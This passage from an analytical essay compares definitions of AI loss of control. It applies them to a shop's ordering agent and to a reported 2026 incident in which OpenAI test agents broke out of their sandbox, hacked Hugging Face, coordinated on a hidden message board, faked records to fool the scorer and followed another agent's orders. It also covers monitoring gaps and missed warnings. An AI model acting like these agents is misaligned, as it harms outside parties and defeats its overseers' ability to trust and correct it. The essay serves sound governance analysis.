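The manager can't read the agent's reasons, so in Kalman's terms the agent isn't fully observable to her. This doesn't affect the verdict on stock, because she can count the boxes. But she can't tell why the agent kept buying cups in 30 runs, so she doesn't know whether clearer wording would fix the problem. She also can't predict when it will happen again, and will only find out when the orders appear on her Friday list.

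That wait matters much more than the speed of the login control. If mistakes happen at random times during the week, she notices them after three and a half days on average and then stops the agent within a minute. A faster control would save her at most a minute, whereas reading the list every day would cut the average wait to half a day.

The published definitions also lead to different conclusions about this agent. The EU's Code includes the ability to reliably direct a system. The manager can't reliably direct the agent to a particular supplier, but she can hardly have lost an ability she never had. Under the Safety Report, she hasn't lost control, because she can easily regain it within a minute.

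### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in isolated environments, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, some agents began getting onto the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and the next day the company found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible.

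OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents were running an internal research model, and the rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

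Under the engineering definition, OpenAI didn't control whether its agents stayed inside the test environment. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but didn't run them on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI checked the monitors against an incident it already understood, after using hindsight to improve its monitoring.

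People did see warning signs, so missing monitors only partly explain the failure. An internal team noticed the agents' messages and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June an alarm led staff to the tests, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, staff rebuilt the affected service, which incidentally erased the message board. The people leading the response didn't understand the board's significance, and by 8 July the agents had built another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The feedback loop therefore also failed between measurement and correction. Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert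 is a false alarm.

The agents also interfered with the measurements. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7 percent of the records they examined. The fakes they found were small experiments meant to deceive the scorer, not people, but they would also have misled anyone who relied on those records. The investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, and they couldn't rule out that it gave them a misleading picture.

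### Orders and penalties in July

The power definition requires comparing what the agents did with and without their instructions. The instructions clearly told them to use only a particular approach to each task, and hundreds of agents went far beyond it. But this doesn't show that the instructions had no effect, since more agents might have done so without them.

OpenAI later built a test for this kind of behaviour and found that agents could become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. A hundredfold drop can mean a lot of power or very little, because M depends on the starting rate. M is 0.495 if the rate falls from 50 percent to 0.5 percent, but only about 0.01 if it falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. OpenAI also changed the software and the instructions together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the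 effect of the instructions.

The agents gained power over each other. One paused because it thought an action was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, which may explain why they accepted these orders. Some agents refused to take part, so reading the message board didn't compel an agent to join.

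The threat definition helps explain why the agents disobeyed their instructions. They expected the scorer to fail them if it caught them cheating, which is a penalty for disobedience. But many had tasks that nobody could complete in the permitted way, so they expected to fail if they obeyed too, and any chance of fooling the scorer made cheating the better option. In the compliance condition, c < L(p₁ − p₀), the chance of the penalty after obeying, p₀, was 1 for these agents. The chance after cheating, p₁, couldn't be higher, so the right-hand side was zero or negative, and no penalty of this kind could have made them obey.

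OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents also believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer they shouldn't have, and other agents recruited them for risky experiments by pointing out that they had no score to lose.

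A larger penalty wouldn't have helped, but reducing p₀ might. OpenAI now rewards its models during training for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent with an impossible task would then have something to gain by saying so. This resembles Schelling's advice to offer immunity to spies who come forward.

### Stopping agents that nobody has noticed

OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing. After the alarm on 19 July, staff began shutting down the tests, and in the first hours of 20 July they closed the message board and removed administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff believed they had shut down all work with that family of models, but they found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

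Under the capability definition, OpenAI therefore had considerable control over whether the agents kept running, but little over whether they attacked another company. Its ability to stop them did not help Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, because nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack. Shepherd's success rate would not reflect this, because nobody tried to stop the agents. On 27 June, staff knew about some of the activity and chose not to stop it, so that was a failure of judgement, not ability. A shutdown test like Palisade's, in which the model has just received a warning, covers neither problem, because the tester already knows when to shut the model down.

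People could reasonably disagree about whether this was a loss of control. It counts as one under the EU's Code, because OpenAI couldn't reliably direct its models. It probably doesn't under the Safety Report, because OpenAI regained control within days, although the response was costly and delayed its research. On Stix and colleagues' scale, it was only a deviation unless it cost more than about $1.4 billion. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and writes as if a real loss of control is still to come.

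Tkeshelashvili and colleagues rank warnings from level 0 to level 5, and the incident fits two very different levels. Level 1 is for behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, which is where these agents were running. Level 4 includes strategic concealment, measurable harm and at least three warning signs in a single case. The agents faked records, took resources without permission, and worked together to get round human control. The scale seems to assume that an AI system in a test can't harm anyone outside it, but that was no longer true in July.

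### Controlling the company

Threats had little effect on the agents, but they can work on OpenAI because a company can understand a law, has money and a reputation to lose, and can't protect itself with backups. Stix and colleagues describe California's Senate Bill 53, which includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify, respond to and report. The EU's Code requires companies to assess and reduce the risk of losing control. Such duties work as threats when the company expects to be penalized for breaking them.

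A regulator that controls a company controls its agents only as far as the company does, and a company that fears a penalty may still be unable to comply. The prospect of a penalty might have persuaded OpenAI to run its monitors on every test, or its staff to stop the run on 27 June. But on 11 July no penalty for OpenAI could have changed what the agents did, because the people it would have influenced didn't know about the attack.

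The regulator also has to find out what happened. The three outside researchers took no payment, received more than a thousand unredacted records and praised OpenAI for bringing them in early. But OpenAI set the limits of their work, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. They focused on 7 to 13 July, and their remit excluded the safeguards, the earlier incidents during training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. A company that decides what outsiders may examine has some control over its chance of a penalty. Punishing every incident that a company reports would make this worse, because it would give the company a reason to keep quiet. A regulator would do better to punish concealment and inaction more heavily than the incident itself.

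### Choosing a definition

A test engineer can do most of her work with the engineering definition. It requires her to state what she is measuring, what limits she has set, and how long it takes to detect and correct a departure from them. She should also ask, as the capability definition does, whether she can stop the system under bad conditions as well as good ones. She would still miss anything outside her measurements. For example, OpenAI's staff treated the outage of 4 July as a security problem in one service and fixed it, but the agents continued to cooperate. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, so an engineer also needs a plan for agents that get out.

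A regulator needs the threat definition for the company and the capability definition for what she demands of it, such as proof that it can shut a model down within an hour of an alarm. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but argues that this still justifies monitoring the abilities that would make them possible. With these two definitions, a regulator would miss systems that no company is running, such as stolen copies, and might miss a gradual transfer of decisions to AI that breaks no rule.

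Someone who asks about the long-run future should care most about the capability definition, applied to people collectively and to a wide range of outcomes, because it matters whether people could still change course if they came to want something different. Stix and colleagues think that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. They argue that ordinary malfunctions could then cause that loss even if every system had the right goals. This is plausible, but like the arguments that permanent control is impossible, it gives little indication of when control would be lost. Someone who considers only the long run could also dismiss the July incident because people recovered from it, and so overlook the faults that made it possible.

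Tests of a single system can miss a slow loss of control. Suppose the wholesaler uses its agent for ten years, until nobody at the firm remembers how to buy stock and the suppliers deal only with software. The manager can still revoke the login within a minute, 50 times out of 50, but she never will, because the shelves would be empty within two weeks. Her agent would still get the same verdicts in all four rows of the table. She would discover the problem only by asking what would happen to the firm in the weeks after she stopped the agent. The Safety Report's definition comes closest to covering this, because it counts control as lost when regaining it is extremely costly, even if still possible.
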